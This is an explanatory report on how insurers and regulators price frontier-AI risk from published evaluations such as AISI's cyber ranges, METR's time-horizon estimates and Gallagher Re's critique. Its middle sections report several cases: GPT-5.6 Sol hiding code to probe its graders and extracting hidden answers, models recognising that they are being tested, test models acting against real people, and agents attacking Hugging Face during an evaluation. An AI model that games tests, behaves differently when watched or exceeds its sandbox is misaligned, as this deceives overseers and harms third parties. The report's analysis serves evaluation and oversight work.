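# How regulators and insurers price frontier AI risk from published evaluation results

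## What is being priced, and from what evidence

Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models that rank among the most capable when they are released. Pricing their risk means putting a cost on the harm they may do. Developers, public institutes and independent evaluators publish test results showing what each model can do and how well its protections hold. Regulators and insurers use the same results, but no test result contains what they need to know: how likely a loss is, how large it would be, and what to charge or require because of it.

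This section uses Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, as its example throughout. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, ran the model through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave it network access at the start.

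Suppose an underwriter, who decides whether an insurer will cover a client and on what terms, is reviewing a hospital's cyber policy for renewal. A supervisor at a public authority has to decide whether banks should do anything differently. Neither can do much with "3 out of 10" alone.

In a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury told financial firms to fix software flaws faster, watch their suppliers and consider whether they have appropriate insurance. They gave no probability or sum of money, cited no test, and said they did not intend to introduce new expectations. They also asserted that current models exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber operations. AISI's test does not support so broad a claim on its own, since AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system.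 Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, reported on 6 October that cyber insurance prices were still falling six months after the model's announcement, despite warnings about it from the head of JPMorgan.

### From score to decision

Between the score and either decision lie several links, and a published evaluation supplies only the earliest of them.

| Link | The question in the network-attack case | Does a published evaluation supply it? |
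|---|---|---|
| Score | How often did the model finish the test? | Yes |
| Capability | Which real networks could it break into? | In part, within the limits of the test conditions |
| Uplift | How much better do attackers do with the model than without it? | Seldom |
| Frequency | How many attacks succeed in a year? | No |
| Severity | What does each successful attack cost? | No |
| Expected loss | What do all the possible losses come to, each weighted by its probability? | No |
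| Decision | What should one charge, exclude, require or permit? | No |

Uplift is how much access to a model increases a person's chance of success or the harm done. Measuring it requires a comparison with people who lack the model, which AISI's test did not include. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks the later links into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. A model can raise any of these, for example by making an attack more likely to succeed, letting the same gang launch more attacks, or making it possible to attack larger and better-defended victims.

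AISI's result mainly helps estimate the probability of success, and only for the part of an attack that comes after the attacker has entered the network. It doesn't measure the number of attackers, which matters a lot because the four quantities are multiplied together. A very capable model that no criminal can obtain adds almost nothing to the expected loss from crime, and Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos Preview at first. A far weaker model that anyone can download for free could add more.

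Researchers usually fill the gap with expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability estimates from specialists. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an exercise in which cybersecurity experts looked at test tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each task, estimated an attacker's chance of success with a model that could solve it. The resulting estimates may be reasonable, but they come from the experts' judgement as much as from the test.

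### Expected loss, premium and loading

*Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, illustrates the insurance terms with an insurer that has 2,000,000 insured units and 100,000 claims costing $300 million in total. In this section, each unit represents one small firm with a year's cover against cyberattack.

- Frequency, how often losses occur, is 100,000 / 2,000,000 = 5%.
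- Severity, how much each one costs, is $300,000,000 / 100,000 = $3,000.
- Expected loss per firm is 5% × $3,000 = $150. Actuaries call this the pure premium.
- The premium, what the firm actually pays, is $200 on average.

The $50 difference between the expected loss and the premium is the loading, which has to cover claims handling, commissions, other expenses and profit.

If a new model makes attacks more common and frequency rises from 5% to 6%, expected loss rises to $180 and most of the loading is gone. At 10%, expected loss reaches $300 and the insurer loses money on the average policy even before expenses. An underwriter can learn from AISI's report that frequency might rise, but not whether it will rise to 5.1% or 10%, and the premium depends on that difference.

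The loading must also cover the cost of holding capital against rare, large losses, which the expected loss alone doesn't show. A 5% chance of losing $3,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $150 million both have an expected loss of $150. An insurer can collect $150 from each of many firms and pay the small, regular losses out of that pool. To cover the rare loss, it must keep a large amount of capital in reserve, and the people who provide that capital want a return on it. The Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body, has held since 1988 that a rate should include a charge for the risk that costs vary at random from what the insurer expected. That charge is hard to set for frontier AI because nobody knows the expected cost well.

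An actuary's figure is only a starting point. The textbook chapter *Premium Foundations* calls a premium built up from costs a "technical price", and managers then look at what competitors charge. Competition could push prices down while expected losses rose, so the falling prices that Sellers reported do not prove that insurers studied the new models and found little risk.

### Prices that insurers state and regulators imply

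The premium is only part of an insurer's price. The policy also has a limit, the most the insurer will pay, and exclusions, the causes of loss it will not cover. An underwriter worried about AI-driven attacks can effectively raise the price by halving a hospital's limit and leaving its premium unchanged. Often the policy does not mention AI. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) covers a study in which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reviewed insurers' filed policies and concluded that most of the market has taken no declared position on AI losses. Under what insurers call silent cover, a conventional policy may pay for an AI loss because its wording neither includes nor excludes it. The client pays a premium calculated without AI in mind.

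Regulators seldom name a price for risk, but their decisions imply one. If a supervisor makes a bank spend £1 million a year on a control against attacks that would cost £100 million each, then on expected loss alone the control is worth its cost only if it prevents at least one attack every hundred years on average. A requirement to hold more capital also costs the firm's owners the return they give up on that money. A fine puts a price on forbidden conduct, though a firm may discount that price by its chance of going undetected.

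A threshold can be the most precise of these instruments. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites American aviation rules, which require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

Thresholds for frontier AI are different, because developers' safety frameworks typically name a capability and require certain safeguards for any model that reaches it. Murray and colleagues object that this approach doesn't measure risk, so nobody can say how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the safeguard is enough. They want policymakers to be able to set thresholds in terms of expected harm. Capability thresholds are easier to check, however, because an evaluator can test whether a model has reached one, whereas a limit on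 expected harm would rest largely on expert estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

### Three exposures

People who talk about insuring AI often mean different losses. There are at least three to distinguish: the developer's liability, losses from errors by a business that deploys a model, and harm done by criminals who use one.

A developer is liable when people harmed by its model sue and win, and the claims can be enormous. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover because insurers balk at their multibillion-dollar lawsuits. Insurers normally spread losses over many similar clients, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

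Businesses that deploy models are far more numerous, and their typical losses are smaller. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of Air Canada's customer-service chatbot, which invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. The report is among the fullest on the subject, though its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells into this market. It distinguishes liability to others from first-party loss, where the business itself suffers the damage, as when an AI agent deletes its owner's database. For either kind, the underwriter wants to know how often a particular system fails at its job. Two systems built on the same model can fail at very different rates, depending on the instructions, data and safeguards around it, so the underwriter can learn almost nothing here from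 AISI's network attack.

It does bear on crime. The hospital in the opening case may use no AI and still lose a week's work to an attacker who uses it, and its cyber policy would probably have to cover the loss. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse. One reason is that cover can encourage the crime, since a gang may prefer victims whose insurers will pay the ransom.

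Some events will fall under more than one of these lines. If a criminal tricks a shop's AI agent into handing over customer data, the loss involves both a crime and the failure of a system the shop deployed, and the customers may also sue the developer. Several insurers could then dispute which of them should pay.

### The parties

Developers build the models and publish system cards, which report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Evaluators test the models or audit developers' claims. AISI is a public evaluator, and third-party evaluators are those outside the developer. Supervisors are public authorities that oversee firms, including banks, insurers and developers. Insurers, also known as carriers, take on specified losses in return for a premium. Reinsurers insure the insurers, so they are especially exposed to a single event that hits many policyholders. Brokers act for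 clients, finding cover and negotiating its terms. Risk modellers build the simulations that insurers use to estimate losses too rare to appear in their own records.

### Why the loss record is thin

An actuary would normally start from past claims. In the method Werner and Modlin describe, the actuary takes the relevant losses, adjusts them for whatever has changed since (inflation, the law, the mix of clients), and projects them onto the period the new policies will cover.

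For frontier AI, Murray and colleagues found few data on realised harm that can be linked directly to AI systems. Trout and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rarely give a cost in dollars. Silent cover worsens the shortage of data, because a claims handler who pays for a break-in under an ordinary cyber policy has no particular reason to record that the intruder used an AI model.

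The available figures are suggestive at best. Clients of the broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. These are counts, and calculating frequencies would require the number of clients in each period. The link to AI is a Marsh executive's judgement. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has tried to measure AI incidents in general relative to usage. According to its index, incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues think the worst single losses grew over much the same period, which would mean that severity rose as frequency fell. They also warn that the incident data are too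 noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions.

The AI systems being insured also keep changing, a problem that more data would not solve. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, which amounts to an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. Longer tasks do not translate directly into larger losses, but claims from two years ago plainly involve different systems. Some claims also take years to report and settle.

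Trout considers the usual complaint about missing data misleading, since every new risk begins without a loss history. In the 1970s, for example, nuclear insurers with very little experience estimated one serious incident in 400 reactor years, compared with one in 20,000 in the latest government report. The insurers were right to within an order of magnitude. AI systems are also much cheaper to stress-test than reactors. Trout accepts that rapid change is a real problem. The nuclear precedent is less reassuring on this point, because reactors stay in service for decades, long enough for a risk estimate to be useful.

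This is why Trout and colleagues want to use tests in place of the missing tables. A tester would run the insured system many times under realistic conditions and count the failures, and the result would serve as a provisional frequency. The method suits a customer-service agent, whose usual tasks a tester can imitate fairly closely, much better than it suits crime, because no tester can simulate how many people will decide to attack a hospital next year.

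## Reading a published evaluation result

A tester's count of successes or failures can substitute for a missing loss record only if the reader knows how the tester got it. Claude Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 attempts came from one version of the model, with particular tools, a fixed budget and one definition of success. Changing any of these may change the count, sometimes by more than the difference between one model and the next. Evaluators usually publish these conditions, but seldom in the headline.

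### The version of the model

Developers often keep training a model after testers receive it, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. AISI's April result on the 32-step range, which it calls The Last Ones, came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems that the April checkpoint had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

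Because the model was still called "Mythos Preview", an insurer with April's score on file would have had no sign that the score was out of date. A twelve-month policy may outlast several checkpoints, and later versions are usually more capable, so an old score will tend to understate the risk.

### Tools and budget

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for each attempt on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with more tokens. So "3 out of 10" is the result at that limit, and an attacker who can pay for more tokens might do better.

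AISI also runs a suite of shorter exercises, each testing a single hacking skill. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in these, a fortieth of the budget, and uses a simple scaffold, the software through which a model runs commands and sees the results. AISI accepts that this setup understates what the models can do. With the token cap in place, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and when AISI lifted the cap, it solved the sixth every time too. AISI keeps the cap to compare models over time, and because without it the models succeed too often for its main measure to work.

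Tools can also change between tests. AISI gave models internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, but in a small number of runs the models used it to act against real people, which was outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened internet controls before resuming most of its testing. These precautions seem sensible, but they make scores harder to compare. Anyone comparing scores from before and after the change has to check whether both models had the same tools, since a model tested offline may do worse than it would for a criminal who gives it internet access.

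The cost of a run matters as well as the success rate, because it affects how many attacks a criminal can afford. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run on Zero Energy, a newer and harder AISI range. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and $429. Even if both models succeed equally often, a gang with $10,000 could afford about 60 attempts with the newer one and 23 with the older.

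### Safeguards on or off

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, while a safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and other protections prevent harmful use. Zero Energy was a capability evaluation, and AISI ran it with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The result therefore overstates what a criminal could get from the public version, and only a safeguard evaluation could estimate by how much.

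Safeguards may justify a smaller discount than their block rate suggests. Suppose a filter stops nine malicious sessions in ten. A criminal who tries once has a 10% chance of getting past it, but one who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if each try is independent and nobody closes the account. A developer that bans people quickly may therefore reduce the risk more than one with a slightly better filter.

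Safeguards also matter less once similar models are free to download, because users can then run them without the developer's filters. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cited AISI's reporting that such open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. Help Net Security reports that he expects open models to match the Astra models on cyber tasks during 2027. The score without safeguards could therefore become the relevant one during a hospital's one-year cyber policy starting in December 2026.

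For a business that deploys a model in customer service, the opposite applies, because its system will run with safeguards on.

### How the evaluator scores success

A model succeeds on The Last Ones only if it completes all 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished 30% of the time. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. A supervisor who looked only at completions would see a sharper improvement than the step counts show. Neither figure measures damage, and an intruder who gets stuck at step 22 may already have reached something worth stealing.

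The choice of run also matters. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the time of the fastest of 12 runs, and the median run took about three times as long. Someone estimating how much time a hospital's staff would have to notice an intrusion should start from the median.

The most awkward scoring problem came up in June 2026, when METR (2026), a research non-profit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules.

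GPT-5.6 Sol broke the task rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR handled these attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
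|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model and the same set of runs. The middle estimate has a very wide interval because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about where a model begins to fail. The interval's upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Instead, it used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-run trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

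The 270-hour figure is a poor guide to ability, since finding an answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. An underwriter covering a business that uses a coding agent might find the rate of cheating more useful than any of the three time horizons, because an agent that games its tests produces software that passes every check but doesn't work, which could well lead to a claim. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the client's agent might cheat at a different rate from the published one.

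Much of the skill a hacking test measures is exploiting flaws that nobody intended. On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. AISI counted those runs as solved and disclosed the error. The error still affects what the score means, because the models in effect began with a foothold that AISI had meant them to earn.

### The number of runs

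Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If the true rate were 30%, ten attempts would often produce two successes or four. The usual way to show this uncertainty is a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, the exact method gives an interval from about 7% to about 65%. The lower end is the true rate at which a model would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time.

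Applying the same calculation to AISI's published counts gives the following intervals. The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

| Model and range | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
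| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The first interval alone is a serious problem for pricing, because the expected loss at 65% is about nine times the expected loss at 7% when everything else in the calculation is fixed.

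The first two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, so a single true rate, such as 45%, would fit both checkpoints. An insurer that doubled its assumed chance of success because the count rose from 3 to 6 might be reacting to luck. If two equally good checkpoints had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, their counts would differ by at least three about 37% of the time.

This doesn't show that the checkpoints were equally good, because with ten runs each, AISI would usually fail to detect even a real doubling from 30% to 60%. The later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is some further evidence that it was better. AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting such a doubling. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on Zero Energy, 42 runs would cost about $7,000, which seems small next to the decisions that might depend on the result.

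The intervals cover only chance variation across repeated attempts on a single simulated network. They leave out a second uncertainty, which is how well that network represents real ones, and more runs would not remove it. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would give a precise success rate for that network, but an insurer with 5,000 client networks would still not know how many of them resemble it. AISI's estimates for long tasks have the same weakness, because they rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

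### The human baseline

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. For its shorter exercises, it timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. A time horizon is measured in human time, so if experts needed twice as long as AISI assumes, every horizon would double without any change in the models.

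These baselines cover speed, but uplift also depends on how often a skilled intruder would succeed without the model. If skilled intruders would finish The Last Ones nine times in ten, a model that finishes it three times in ten adds little skill, and the extra risk comes from many cheap attacks or from unskilled people who can now attempt them. If they would finish it only one time in ten, the model could also make the most capable attackers more dangerous. AISI did not measure uplift on Zero Energy either.

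### A simulated network and a defended one

In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, and said future tests would include hardened and actively defended networks. The Zero Energy test partly meets that goal. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections and a special workstation for administrators. The models had to take over the Windows systems in the research section. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both Astra models did so in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

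| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | A well-defended company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the target | AISI planted one | No planted route | No planted route |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Further inside than AISI intended, without login details | Usually outside |
| Automated defences | None | Endpoint protection on, some Windows protections off | Several layers |
| Response to alarms | None | None | A security team investigates and cuts off access |
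| Computing | A small company network | A small network without cloud services or real users | Often cloud-based, with many users and some old equipment |

The absence of a security team probably matters most, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, which would give alert staff a good deal of time to notice it and shut it out. Nobody knows how far its success rate would fall if they tried. Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

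Some of the differences make real networks easier to attack, however. Real networks accumulate neglected equipment and have users whom an attacker can fool. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He didn't estimate that share, which an insurer would need to know.

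### When a test stops measuring

Contamination, where a model has trained on a test's questions or close copies of them, can inflate the score on even a carefully run test. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 of a test's 100 questions and can solve half of the other 60. It scores 70%, but it would score only 50% on new questions. A business that read the score as a 30% failure rate would see 50% in practice. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in June 2026 that developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Zero Energy is less exposed to contamination because AISI planted no route and there was no official solution for a model to memorise.

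Saturation means the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. Gallagher Re cited Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored about 95% on the science test GPQA Diamond, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored about 98% on the programming test HumanEval. AISI's shorter exercises were also saturated by the spring, when Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt despite the token cap.

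Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a more recent test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it on its first attempt. Since both Astra models have perfect records, a reader can now compare them only on time and cost. AISI regards the results as a minimum, and a better model could not score higher. An insurer that used such a test to adjust premiums would charge the same for two models that might differ a lot.

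Some models also recognise that they are being tested. Fortune (2025), citing the model's system card, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. In June 2026 METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but gave no rate. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will fail less often in tests than in use.

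GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and METR took some comfort from OpenAI having noticed and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. An underwriter would normally charge less when the rate of bad behaviour falls, but for this kind of test the underwriter first needs some assurance that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

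### Gallagher Re's objection

Everything so far assumes that the test measures something relevant. Ed Pocock, head of cyber security at Gallagher Re, doubts that most benchmarks do so for insurers. In *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026), he said that benchmarks indicate what a model can do under controlled conditions, whereas insurers want to know how models fail, how often, and whether many could fail together.

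A benchmark score measures the second of these only for the benchmark's own questions. A model that scores 98% gets 2% of those questions wrong, but a client's customers will ask different ones, some of them confused or hostile. The score also doesn't show how serious each failure is. A coding mistake that crashes the program at once takes the client an hour to fix, but if one silently corrupts invoices for six months, the client may have a large claim.

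Benchmark scores are even less informative about whether failures at different firms will be correlated. If 1,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance of an AI failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and hardly ever more than 20. If the firms all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer gets no claims in most years and 1,000 claims in one year out of a hundred. The average number of claims is the same in both cases, and the benchmark score could be too. Gallagher Re adds that models may come to behave alike when developers all train them towards the same narrow tests, which would make shared failures more likely.

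Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, wants evaluators to test systems with realistic and hostile inputs, and to repeat the tests as models are updated. According to Global Reinsurance, it wants them to measure how often a model invents facts, how consistent its decisions are, how it fails, and whether failures could happen across deployments at the same time. It also argues that insurers cannot properly price models that independent evaluators cannot access. Gallagher Re earns money by arranging reinsurance, so it has an interest in a larger market for AI cover, though that doesn't make its objection wrong.

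### The case for a common yardstick

According to Mixides (2026), in *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*, Gallagher Re grants that benchmarks help in controlled settings. This matters to insurers because they often have to judge whether a risk has changed since they last set a price, and for this they need the same measurement at different dates. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says AISI can compare models like for like because it has run the same cyber tests since 2023. The comparison is not quite like for like, since AISI has changed the number of runs and gives models more tokens on the harder exercises. Still, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, an increase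 that changes in test conditions can't plausibly explain in full.

AISI's trend estimates show the value and limits of a fixed measure. They track the length of the longest cyber task that models complete 80% of the time under the 2.5-million-token cap. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling over a one-year policy. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend did not depend on one result. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but they came so close to the top of the scale that AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

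A large rise in a benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a large rise in losses. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that some people think the alarm over Mythos Preview was exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. A few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare disasters, but the argument is a reason not to infer a loss rate directly from a score.

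Pocock seems right that insurers cannot use today's benchmarks to determine how large a risk is. Benchmarks are better at showing that an existing estimate is out of date. Haigh used Zero Energy in this way when he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably outdated, without claiming to know what the new figure should be. The tests that Gallagher Re wants would also have to be standardised for insurers to compare clients. One of the broker's own examples of progress is a benchmark, an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that scores invented facts as well as correct answers. Much of the disagreement is about what benchmarks should measure.

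### A checklist

Stanford HAI, a university institute, advises policymakers to ask what exactly someone claims about an AI system, what they actually tested, and what evidence connects the two. For a frontier model's published score, that comes down to questions like these:

1. Which checkpoint did the evaluator test, when, and does the insured business or the likely attacker use that one or a later one?
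2. What tools, token budget and scaffold did it have, and was it still improving when the budget ran out?
3. Were the safeguards on? If not, could an attacker get the model, or one like it, without them?
4. What counted as success, how did the evaluator treat cheating, and is the headline figure the best run or the typical one?
5. How many runs were there, on how many different tasks or networks, and how wide is the 95% interval?
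6. Did anyone measure how people do without the model, or only estimate it?
7. Which defences would the real target have that the test lacked?
8. Could the model have seen the answers, reached the top of the scale or recognised the test?
9. Does the result give any rate of failure in ordinary use, and any sign of whether failures would come together?

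## Judging the evaluator and its access

Suppose one in five AI agents whose owners want insurance has a serious fault, and two testing firms offer the same certificate. One firm finds 90% of serious faults, the other finds half, and neither fails a sound agent. About 2.4% of the agents the first firm passes will have a serious fault, compared with about 11% of those the second passes. An underwriter who treats the two certificates alike will charge both groups the same, although agents in the second group are more than four times as likely to have a serious fault.

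Underwriters will rarely know a tester's detection rate, so they have to judge it from who pays the tester, what the tester could see, who could block or edit the report, and what the tester loses by being wrong.

### Who tests and who pays

The public institutes include Britain's AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American government's standards institute. METR and Apollo Research do similar work outside government, and Trout and colleagues call them "quasi-nonprofits". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is another non-profit. Irregular is a commercial tester, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties certification to insurance.

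| Evaluator | Who typically pays | Where pressure may come from | What it loses if it misses a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute | Taxpayers | Government priorities, and the need for developers' cooperation | Credibility and political support |
| Non-profit | Donors, sometimes with free computing from the developer | The need for continued access | Credibility and future grants |
| Commercial tester | Clients, who may include the developer | The hope of repeat business | Clients who wanted a trusted name |
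| Certifier tied to insurance | The business that wants a certificate or cover | The wish to sell policies | Credibility, and also money if it bears part of the claim |

Developers can't cut off AISI's budget, but AISI still needs their help. It ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which an outsider can't normally arrange alone. A public institute that angers a developer might lose its most useful tests even if its funding is unaffected.

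Non-profits can depend on developers for computing as well as access. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. That would pay for roughly 2,400 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. Credits are less worrying than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them, but an evaluator that needs them for its next investigation has some reason to stay on good terms with the company it investigates.

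METR also did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If models in that family tend to overlook the same kinds of misconduct, the investigating model could miss what the attacking model did. An evaluator could check for this by having people, or another developer's model, review a sample of the same records.

A developer's power over publication can matter more than its funding of the evaluator. Suppose ten evaluators test a model, three find serious problems, and the developer may block any report. The public could see only the seven clean reports, even if all ten evaluators were honest and competent. Developers have good reasons to want some control, because a report may contain trade secrets or instructions that would help a criminal. A right to delay a report for a fixed time, or to remove details and disclose the removal, would meet most of those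 concerns without letting the developer suppress the finding.

### What each level of access can support

| Access | What the evaluator can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product behaves for an ordinary user on the day of the test | What the model could do without its filters |
| Unreleased version | Whether a problem exists before the public can use the model | Whether the developer changed the model before release |
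| Safeguards removed | What the model can do when no filter blocks the request | How much of that an ordinary user could obtain |
| Internal records | Whether the developer followed its own procedures, and what happened in a past incident | Whether the records are complete |
| Staff embedded at the developer | How the developer changes and uses its models between releases | Anything the staff may not see or repeat |

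When testers have only public access, a success is better evidence of what a model can do than a refusal. If someone with an ordinary account gets a model to write a working attack, the model can do it. A refusal shows that a filter stopped that attempt, but a more persistent user may get past it. Public access may still be enough for an underwriter who covers a shop's customer-service agent, since the shop has the same kind of access.

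An evaluator can use a developer's internal records to answer questions that more testing can't. With OpenAI's monitoring records, for example, it could look for cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had missed. It could also check the benchmark scores that METR took from OpenAI.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. The main attraction is continuity. A tester who visits once before release will not see later checkpoints, but someone who works there every week might. Embedded staff could also see how a developer uses a model internally before anyone outside has access to it.

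That closeness makes embedded evaluators dependent on the goodwill of the people they assess, and they may come to share those people's assumptions. An insurer would need to know who chooses the evaluators, who can dismiss them, which systems they may inspect, and whether they can warn a regulator without the developer's permission. If evaluators can't report to anyone outside the company, the insurer has little more than the developer's own word, even if they can inspect everything.

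### When a test reaches a real company

Evaluators have to contain the models they test as well as measure them. AISI failed to contain them in a few runs. In a more serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026 during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and METR published its investigation on 26 August. An underwriter who renewed a policy in early August would have known about the attack but would not have had METR's account of it.

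A containment failure also casts doubt on the score. If testers believe a model is isolated when it can reach the internet, their report leaves out a tool the model had. The score may be too high for an isolated system, or may reflect answers the model found online. Testers who got one setting wrong may have got others wrong too, so readers should want to know how they found the error and whether they re-examined earlier results.

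Anthropic's models had also reached real companies in misconfigured tests, and Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July. Stopping risky tests until they are safe makes sense, but it interrupts the supply of evidence. An insurer that tracks external results would see no new bad ones during a halt and could easily mistake this for stability while the models kept improving. An underwriter should probably increase the loading during a halt, because uncertainty has grown even if the expected loss has not changed.

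### Who must have an audit, and who may perform one

Three state laws signed in 2026 deal with this work.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 6 July | 9 September | 9 September |
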